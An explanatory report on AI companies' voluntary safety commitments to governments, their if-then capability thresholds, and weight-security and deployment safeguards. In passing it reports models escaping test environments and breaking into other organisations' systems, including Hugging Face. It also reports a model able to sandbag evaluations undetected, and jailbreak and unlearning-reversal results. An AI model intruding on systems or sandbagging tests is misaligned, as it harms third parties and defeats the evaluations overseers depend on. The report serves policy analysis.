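# AI companies' voluntary commitments to governments and the security rules they tie to model capability

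## What the commitments are and what they protect

Since July 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have publicly promised to manage the dangers of those systems. They made some of these promises to governments, most often to the White House, and wrote others into their own policies. They have promised to test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, limit what users can get out of them and report on the results. The commitments are voluntary because no law required them when the companies made them, and breaking one carries no penalty of its own. Lawmakers in the European Union and California have since tied legal duties to some of the companies' policies.

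### Frontier models and their weights

The commitments concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026) defines frontier AI by capability, without a fixed threshold for model size or the computing power used in training, so the boundary moves with the technology. American bills often set a high threshold for training computing power instead, as the Washington think tank CSIS noted in *Toward a Federal Framework*. A company's own policy can therefore cover a model that a statute does not.

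Anthropic's Mythos system illustrates the abilities at stake. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser. It wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run.

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The weights determine how the model generates its outputs, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues explained in a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific survey backed by more than 30 countries. The finished weights are computer files, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

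When a customer uses a commercial model, the weights stay on machines under the company's control. The company can screen requests and answers, log them and close the customer's account. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of these controls, and the company cannot correct or withdraw the stolen copy.

Companies also train their models to refuse dangerous requests. This protection remains in the weights if they are stolen, but it is weak against anyone who can train the model further. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. Researchers have tried to make such models "unlearn" harmful knowledge, and Bengio and colleagues reported that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the effect. A thief could do the same to a stolen model. Removing dangerous material from the training data beforehand seems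 to hold up better, but developers are reluctant to give up abilities that customers value, such as writing code, even when those abilities are also useful to attackers.

### Security controls and deployment safeguards

Companies therefore promise two separate sets of protections. Security controls stop people or AI systems from stealing or tampering with the weights. They have to work against both outside hackers and insiders, such as employees or contractors who misuse their access. Deployment safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help from a model they are allowed to use. They include training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, checking identities and monitoring use. The research nonprofit METR compared the published policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found deployment measures in all twelve and weight security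 in all but that of the South Korean company Naver.

A failure of deployment safeguards does more limited harm than a theft of the model's weights. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who had ten attempts at slipping a malicious instruction past a model succeeded about half the time, based on developers' figures for models released up to July 2025. Each success gets the attacker one harmful result, and the company can study it and repair the gap, but someone who steals the weights permanently gets everything the model can do.

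Deployment safeguards and security controls also fall due at different times. In the passages of OpenAI's policy that METR quoted, a model that reaches the "High" capability level needs deployment safeguards before release, but security controls while it is still in development. A model can be stolen before it is released, so one that a company uses only internally can need strong security and hardly any safeguards against misuse by the public.

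For a company that publishes its model weights, deciding whether to release a model serves the purpose that security serves at other companies. Meta's 2025 policy ruled out releasing a model at its "high" risk level, and the Emirati company G42 mentioned open release only at the lowest of its four levels. The second full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes both in its comparison of company policies.

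### The if-then form

Many of the promises are if-then commitments. A company describes a level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, and promises to have stronger protections once a model reaches it. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the developer commits to enhanced security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

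The company first designs tests of whether the model gives a novice that help. It runs them, usually before release, and decides whether the results show that the model has crossed the threshold. If so, it installs the protections or, if it cannot, withholds the model. METR found that nine of the twelve policies include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions for halting development.

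If-then commitments let a company promise in advance how it will handle dangers that do not exist yet. Anthropic (2026), explaining a rewrite of its policy, said it had adopted them to deal with risks that were absent when it first wrote the policy but could emerge quickly. Under such commitments, a company has to apply strong protections only to the models that need them.

The weak point of these commitments is the condition that triggers them. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each applied stronger protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons, though the tests had not shown that they would. Anthropic later wrote that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Anyone judging such a commitment has to establish whether it takes effect when a company confirms that a model has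 a dangerous ability or when the company can no longer rule that out.

### Three kinds of document

These commitments appear in agreements with governments, in companies' own policies and in laws. People call all three "frameworks", which causes a lot of confusion.

These commitments are texts that company leaders endorse in front of government officials. Seven companies made the first such commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more followed that September, including Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, according to a White House fact sheet copied on Longterm Wiki. Some later commitments were narrower. In May 2026, for example, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let US officials examine new models before release, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

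The broadest recent commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes four sets of practices in the Accord, covering internal controls, dedicated safety teams, outside auditors and board oversight. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls the same pact the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The news site Semafor called it nonbinding, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

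Companies' agreements with governments are not always public. In August 2026, a White House meeting between officials and the leading AI companies produced a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. The government kept the text private, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. A month later, a coalition of advocates wrote to President Trump asking him to publish it, and the advocacy group ARI (2026) posted the letter.

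A safety framework here means a company's published policy on how it assesses and manages severe risks from its models. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Most of the if-then commitments are in these documents, which each company writes and can change itself. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced commitments through successive versions and counted 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 of which weakened, removed or relocated them. (Language models did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently.) Zhu also found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file with altered text at the same web address or under the same version label, so it is worth saving a dated copy of any framework one plans to rely on.

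The relevant laws either require a company to have a framework or refer to the one it has. An October 2025 article by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, described the first American example, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). It requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is harder to classify because companies choose whether to sign it, but it is meant to help them meet duties under the EU AI Act, and signers must send each update of their framework to the EU's AI Office.

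The categories overlap. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised governments that they would write safety frameworks, and that promise led to many of the frameworks that now exist. Anthropic now keeps both a Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes. When it rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it moved its commitments on security audits to the Frontier Compliance Framework, and Zhu found nothing in Anthropic's account of the revision that connected the two documents. A reader who checked only the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy could conclude that Anthropic had dropped those audits.

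### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House | Longterm Wiki |
| September 2023 | Eight more companies make commitments to the White House | Longterm Wiki |
| September 2023 | Anthropic writes its first Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic |
| November 2023 | Governments hold the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain | Bengio and colleagues |
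| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul; four join later | METR |
| 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force | Bengio and colleagues |
| December 2024 | An industry alliance releases safety pledges by 17 Chinese companies | Bengio and colleagues |
| May 2025 | Anthropic activates ASL-3, its stricter set of protections, for the first time | Anthropic |
| 2025 | The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appears | Bengio and colleagues |
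| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Carnegie Endowment |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | National Law Review |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic replaces its policy with version 3.0 | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to government review before release | Washington Examiner |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump issues an executive order on AI, which the August framework supports | ARI |
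| August 2026 | The White House and leading companies settle on a private review framework | Nolan |
| 29 September 2026 | Leaders of six companies sign the Accord | Deutscher |
| 3 December 2026 | Officials and company leaders set the first deadlines under the Accord | Political Wire |

### How many companies have published a framework

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The number more than doubled that year, but in September 2026 Zhu still counted twelve developers with a published framework.

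The content of the frameworks has changed more than their number. Zhu's data include 2026 revisions by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI, so half of the frameworks that Bengio and colleagues summarised in February are no longer current.

Twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments, but eight of them had not published a full framework by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The other two were IBM, which had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a policy for AI that runs on devices. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to June 2026, found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek and urged Mistral to publish a full one. Mistral has signed the EU code,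 so it may have to give the AI Office a framework that the public has not seen.

Not every published framework contains an if-then commitment. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, but not in the policies from Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA.

### Questions for judging a commitment

Anyone who has to carry out one of these commitments, or decide whether a company kept it, needs answers to six questions.

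1. What did the company promise? The answer depends on the document, the version and the verb. Anthropic, for example, publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it expressly distinguishes from "hard commitments", and missing one of those goals is a different matter from breaking a promise.

2. By when? Under the Accord, companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. An if-then commitment usually has no calendar date. It falls due when a model reaches the threshold, which may be months before the public hears of the model.

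3. Was the condition met? This applies only to conditional promises, and the evidence is mostly the company's own test results and its reading of them.

4. Was the safeguard in place at that moment? Security controls and deployment safeguards need separate answers, since a company can have good filters and poorly protected weights.

5. Who can check? A company has sound reasons to keep the details of its security from the public, because attackers would read them too. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether companies comply with their frameworks. They put this down to how new the frameworks are, how little information is public and the lack of standardised external audits.

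6. What follows if the company did not do it? For a purely voluntary promise, there may be no consequence beyond criticism. Where a statute such as SB 53 obliges a company to comply with its own framework, the same lapse can also break the law.

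## What companies have promised governments

Companies first promised governments a list of good practices. They later added conditions for stopping work, access for government testers and, most recently, outside auditors. The newer promises do not replace the older ones. For example, the Accord of September 2026 contains no promise to protect model weights from theft, so anyone judging a company on that point has to consult texts from 2023 and 2024.

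### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to:

1. have their own staff and outside experts attack new models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments
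3. protect model weights against hackers and insiders
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses
5. develop watermarks or similar ways of telling when audio or images come from AI
6. publish a report on each significant new model, covering its safety tests and its limits
7. research the risks of AI to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

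The commitment on weights covers "unreleased AI model weights for models in scope". On a natural reading, the weights of a commercial model are unreleased as long as the files stay with the company, even if millions of people use the model. Once a company publishes its weights, it no longer has to protect them. The company promises to treat weights in scope as core intellectual property and to give access only to people whose jobs require it. It also promises to run a programme for detecting insider threats, in line with how it protects its most valuable trade secrets, and to store and use the weights in "an appropriately secure environment".

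It is less clear which models the commitments cover. They apply to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan among the models of the day. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover every leading model since then. If the frontier moves as new models are released, they cover only a model more powerful than everything already released, and wouldn't apply to a company in second place. The list of named models supports the first reading, but a company could still argue for the second.

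The eight commitments do not specify what happens after a bad test result. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, pointed out that the companies had not explained how red-teaming would affect the decision to release a model. They also had not said whether outside experts would test the release version or an earlier one.

Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) shows that they accepted the same wording on model weights. Apple became the sixteenth signer in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

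The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. President Trump repealed many of President Biden's AI guardrails within hours of returning to office in January 2025 (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order*, 2026). He could not repeal the companies' promises, and neither his executive order of June 2026 nor the Accord created regulations that would end them, so on paper the commitments still stand. But the administration that received them has left office, and the White House pages that record them are archived and no longer updated. Outside researchers have since scored the companies on how well they kept the commitments.

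### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced a second set of commitments. The 16 original signers were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more, 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA, joined later.

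*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy database AGORA, includes all eight practices from the White House list. Companies based in France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China therefore promised to protect unreleased weights, as only North American and British companies had done before.

The signers also supplied what GovAI had found missing, a rule for what to do with the results of a risk assessment. It works in steps:

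- The company assesses the risks of a model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless it reduced them.
- It explains how it will keep risks below those thresholds. The measures include "robust security controls for unreleased model weights".
- If a model reaches a threshold, the company carries on only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below it.
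- If no safeguard can achieve that, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The last of these steps is the most far-reaching promise companies have made to any government. It covers development as well as release, so a company cannot satisfy it by keeping a dangerous model for its own staff. The company alone sets the threshold, measures the risk and decides whether its safeguards have reduced it enough.

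Signers of the Seoul commitments may define their thresholds by what a model can do, but they may also use estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, so a Seoul threshold is not necessarily a capability threshold. If the threshold is based on risk, a company can keep developing a model with very dangerous abilities as long as it believes its safeguards are good enough. The signers did agree to explain how they chose their thresholds and to give specific examples of intolerable situations. They also agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

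The provisions on openness are weaker. A signer may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. It should still share the details with trusted bodies such as its home government. It must explain how outsiders take part in assessing its models and its compliance, "if at all", so a company could meet that requirement by stating that none do. Signers may change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons.

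The companies agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Several missed that date.

These commitments have outlasted a change of government in Britain. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, which announced them, lost office in July 2024. Its successor added organisations to the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, a few days before the French summit. This shows that the new government still recognised the commitments, but it is no evidence that anyone in government was checking whether companies kept them.

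### Government testing before release

Neither the White House list nor the Seoul text gave officials access to a model. American companies began to agree to such access on a larger scale in 2026, through two separate arrangements.

In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share their models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing centre of the US Department of Commerce. According to *The Washington-Silicon Valley Accord* (2026), a post on a personal blog, the tests focus on catastrophic risks from hacking and biological weapons. The post calls CAISI a "federal gatekeeper", which probably overstates its power, because an agreement to share models would not by itself let CAISI stop a release.

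President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up the other arrangement. Under the order, federal agencies develop a classified set of tests for a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. The early access is meant to help those partners protect critical infrastructure.

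Under the order, the 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, although press reports commonly describe them as a period before public release. Partners may get a model earlier than the public. Anthropic, for instance, first gave Mythos to a small group that included big technology companies and banks. The government could therefore see such a model well over a month before the public does.

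The length of the review was contentious. Earlier drafts had set it at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Trump called off a signing ceremony on 21 May because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Under the version he signed, this part of the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order.

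Some people who approved of the voluntary approach also criticized the order. Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute told O'Brien that it was a step in the right direction but gave the NSA director too much discretion. He feared the government could "weaponize" it against a company it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic, which was then in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

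The order calls for "appropriate" protection against hackers and insiders while the government has access to a model. This protection matters because each additional party with access gives thieves another target. The order sets no security requirement for a company's own copy of its weights.

The private framework that companies accepted in August puts this part of the order into practice. Nolan reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that agreed to it, and that the unpublished details include which models it covers and at what thresholds. A 28-member coalition, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework. In the letter, which ARI posted, the coalition accepted that national security might justify withholding some parts but wanted the standards, requirements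 and structure made public. It warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

Because the threshold is classified, outsiders have almost no way to tell whether a company has kept this promise. A company that releases a powerful model without a government review may have broken its word, or the model may have fallen below the threshold.

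Neither arrangement has been through a change of government yet. Executive orders are easy to revoke, and this one partly replaced work that the same administration had undone. Democratic Senator Mark Warner welcomed the order but said the administration had found it needed to "redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year".

### The Accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is under 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP. Hiscott and Hendrycks explained in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026) that "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred name for AI.

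Trump and six executives signed the Accord on 29 September: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Later statements list SpaceX as the signer in place of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg reportedly proposed the Accord to Trump at a state dinner for China's President Xi and then drafted it, so Meta may have chosen much of the wording of its own commitments.

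The signers committed themselves to four "layers of controls and audits", which the Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes at length:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned, both in training and in use, in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". It also ensures that its models do not break into technical systems "in unintended ways".
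2. **An internal team.** The team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** It independently assesses the same thing.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the teams and the auditors and see that the company deals with what they find.

The mention of cybersecurity concerns attacks that a model might carry out or assist. None of the four layers deals with attackers who want to steal the model. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) linked the wording to disclosures that summer by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission.

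The four layers also contain no threshold and no promise to stop, which together are the central element of the Seoul commitments. A company that discovers a dangerous ability has to fix any "issues", but the Accord does not define that term or require the company to hold back the model in the meantime.

At first the Accord had no dates. On 3 December 2026 the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. Stan set them out from the White House statement:

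| What each company is to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check whether it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

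The companies committed to some measures more firmly than others. In the White House statement, quoted from a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they "agreed" to hire an auditor and "committed" to minimum standards. They said only that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet, so a company that misses that target by holding the first meeting in March will not have broken a promise.

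The order of the dates is also awkward. Companies are to hire their auditors up to a month before they have minimum standards to audit, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. It is also unclear how independent an auditor can be when the company it audits hires it.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Because Trump signed it personally and his administration oversees it, nobody knows yet whether a successor would keep asking about it.

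### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web described it that month in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

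OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Accord and the Paris Call. Google and Meta signed only the Accord, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. Neither the United States nor China joined. The Paris Call is too recent to have faced a change of government, but because several governments signed it, it should depend less on any one of them.

### How the promises compare

| Promise | Signers | Security content | Deadline | Verifier | Stated consequence |
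|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 7 companies, 16 by July 2024 | Limit access to unreleased weights, detect insider threats, store weights securely | None; in effect until regulations replace them | None | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 organisations, later 20 | Security controls for unreleased weights as a means of staying below risk thresholds | Framework due by February 2025 | None required | None for a breach; the signer promises to stop if it cannot reduce the risk enough |
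| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Tests for dangerous abilities | Before release | CAISI | None reported |
| Review under the June 2026 order | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | Tests of hacking ability; protection while the government has access | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Government, with the NSA director deciding which models qualify | None; the order authorises no licensing |
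| The Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (now in SpaceX) | Controls on what models do; nothing on theft of weights | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | An auditor that the company hires, and a board committee | None; "morally binding" |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 countries and 10 companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | Outside testing "where appropriate"; alerts about serious incidents | None | None reported | None reported |

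Companies promised to protect their model weights only in the White House and Seoul commitments, and neither names anyone to check that they do. The promises that involve a tester or an auditor are about how models behave. Amazon and Microsoft made both sets of commitments, so they are still committed to protecting their weights even though they are not part of the Accord.

### Which words can anyone check?

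A promise is checkable if some possible evidence would show that the company had broken it. Whether anyone can get that evidence is a separate question, since an auditor inside the company sees records that the public does not. The table below applies this test to each phrase of the 2023 commitment on weights and of the Accord's sentence on auditors, in which the auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

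| Promise | Words | Someone with public information | An auditor with access to records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Treat weights as "core intellectual property" | Cannot test | Cannot test; the phrase names no specific act |
| 2023 | Limit access to "those whose job function requires it" | Cannot test without a leak or a court case | Can compare the access list with people's duties |
| 2023 | Establish an "insider threat detection program" | Can only read the company's own description | Can confirm that it exists |
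| 2023 | "robust" | Cannot test | Cannot test; the text gives no measure |
| 2023 | "consistent with" the protection of trade secrets | Cannot test | Can compare the two, but equally poor protection of both would pass |
| 2023 | "appropriately secure environment" | Cannot test | Cannot test; the company decides what is appropriate |
| Accord | "partner with" an auditor | Can test once the company names one | Can test |
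| Accord | "external" | Can test once the company names the auditor | Can test |
| Accord | "independent" | Can look for financial ties, but no rule says which ones disqualify | The same |
| Accord | "carry out independent assessments" | Can test only if someone publishes them | Can test, but with no finishing date the company can always answer "not yet" |
| Accord | "operating as intended" | Cannot test | Can test only against the company's own intentions |

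A company whose model weights were stolen could still claim to have kept most of its 2023 security commitments. It promised a secure environment "to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release", and almost any protection reduces that risk somewhat. It could also say that its security was appropriate to the threats it knew about, and the text sets no standard by which a critic could dispute this. The exception is the rule that limits access to employees who need the weights. The company would have broken that rule if an investigation found that the thief had used the account of an employee with no such need.

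The Accord's most troublesome phrase is "operating as intended," which refers to the intentions of the company that designed the controls. If a company intends its monitoring to catch one attack in ten, and it does, the auditor can truthfully report success. Under this wording, an auditor can check whether a control works as designed but has no grounds for saying that the design is too weak. The minimum standards due in January could fix this, but each company is to have its own "internal" standards, and the White House statement does not require anyone to publish them.

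The December deadlines make part of the Accord easier to check. From 1 January 2027, anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are. A company that names its auditor gives good evidence that it has kept its promise to have one, but a refusal would prove nothing, because the companies have not promised to make the name public.

Better drafting could remove most of these problems. For instance, a company could promise that from a stated date no more than 50 people will be able to copy the weights of any unreleased model, and that a named auditor will check the access records against that limit every three months and publish the number found. Outsiders would still have to trust the auditor, but they would know what the auditor had checked, and any published number above 50 would show a breach. The drawback for the company is that it could no longer decide afterwards what its promise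 meant.

### Are voluntary promises worth having?

The main argument for voluntary commitments is speed. The 2023 commitments took effect immediately, and the companies agreed to the government review framework about two months after Trump ordered it. Voluntary commitments can also cover companies in different countries more easily than statutes can. No single legislature could have bound all the Seoul signers, who came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia.

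Supporters also value flexibility, because the science of testing models changes quickly and a law could lock in a poor method. The Seoul signers reserved the right to change their approach, and the Accord's signers agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. This flexibility also lets companies lower their standards, and Zhu's count of changes to company frameworks suggests that they often do.

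Governments have also used voluntary promises as a basis for later rules. The Biden administration described the 2023 commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and Biden built on them in an executive order that October. The Accord's signers accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Promises can serve this purpose only if they are public. The coalition that wrote to Trump in September noted that Congress could not draw on the review framework for legislation without full access to it.

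The objection to these promises is that they bind no one. GovAI doubted how much force the 2023 commitments would have on their own. The Accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump's executive order gives nobody rights they can enforce against the government. Companies can also decline to sign, as Amazon and Microsoft did with the Accord, and they have faced few public consequences. Amodei, who signed the Accord, said at the White House that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion", as Rugaber and colleagues reported.

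The objection is correct about enforcement, but a promise without a penalty can still be useful if people can tell whether the company kept it. The Accord's deadline for hiring an auditor is unenforceable, but by January people will be able to see which companies have hired one and question those that haven't. The promise of an "appropriately secure environment" is too vague to check this way. Legislators who want to build on these texts would have to rewrite the vague parts first. A law that copied the phrase "operating as intended" would let a regulator punish companies whose controls malfunction, but it would let each company decide how strong those controls should be.

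## Setting a capability threshold and judging whether a model has reached it

A company sets the capability threshold in an if-then commitment by choosing a threat, describing the ability that would make the threat realistic, and picking tests to serve as a proxy for that ability. To judge whether a model has reached the threshold, the company has to elicit everything the model can do, allow for progress before the next test, and decide who makes the final judgement.

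### Choosing a threat and describing the ability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit rules for choosing a threat. OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible route from the model to the harm.
- OpenAI can measure the ability involved.
- The harm is severe, which means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
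- People could not already cause it with older tools, such as those of 2021.
- It takes effect at once, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

OpenAI judged that biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement meet all five criteria. It lists nuclear and radiological weapons only as an area for research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A very serious danger can therefore lack a threshold because it is hard to measure.

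The company then describes the dangerous ability. A good description specifies who the attacker is, what the model helps them do and what they could have done without it. OpenAI's lower threshold for biological weapons, called "High", concerns "novices" with a basic technical background. A model reaches this threshold if it gives them meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

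Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its threshold on novel weapons. The fixed year matters because, if a company compared each model only with the one before, small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single model crossing the threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI as its baseline.

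### Testing for the ability

Nobody can safely test whether a novice could build a weapon with a model's help, so companies test parts of the task. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages, from the initial idea through acquiring materials to release, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI also tests whether the model can use tools, for instance to order ingredients online.

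OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers before deployment. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have the dangerous ability being tested. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an outside assessment, if it needs more evidence. If the scores stay below the thresholds, the group may stop there. A test that underestimates a model is therefore more dangerous than one that overestimates it, because testing may end before anyone finds the error.

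A capable model can score badly if, for example, it refuses to answer or the testers give it poor tools. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, on its highest settings and with the best available scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, testers should also train the model further, as an attacker could. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do.

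Companies do not always manage this. In an October 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. OpenAI made a more consequential mistake in 2026, when one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

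A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model could sandbag without detection in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, but OpenAI did not report that it does so unprompted. OpenAI's framework offers two remedies: find a way of testing that overcomes the sandbagging, or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's true score. Both are hard to apply if testers cannot tell that the model is sandbagging.

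### Allowing for progress before the next test

A model safely below a threshold today may not stay there, because developers keep training it and building better tools around it. Companies therefore try to trigger a warning before the model reaches the threshold.

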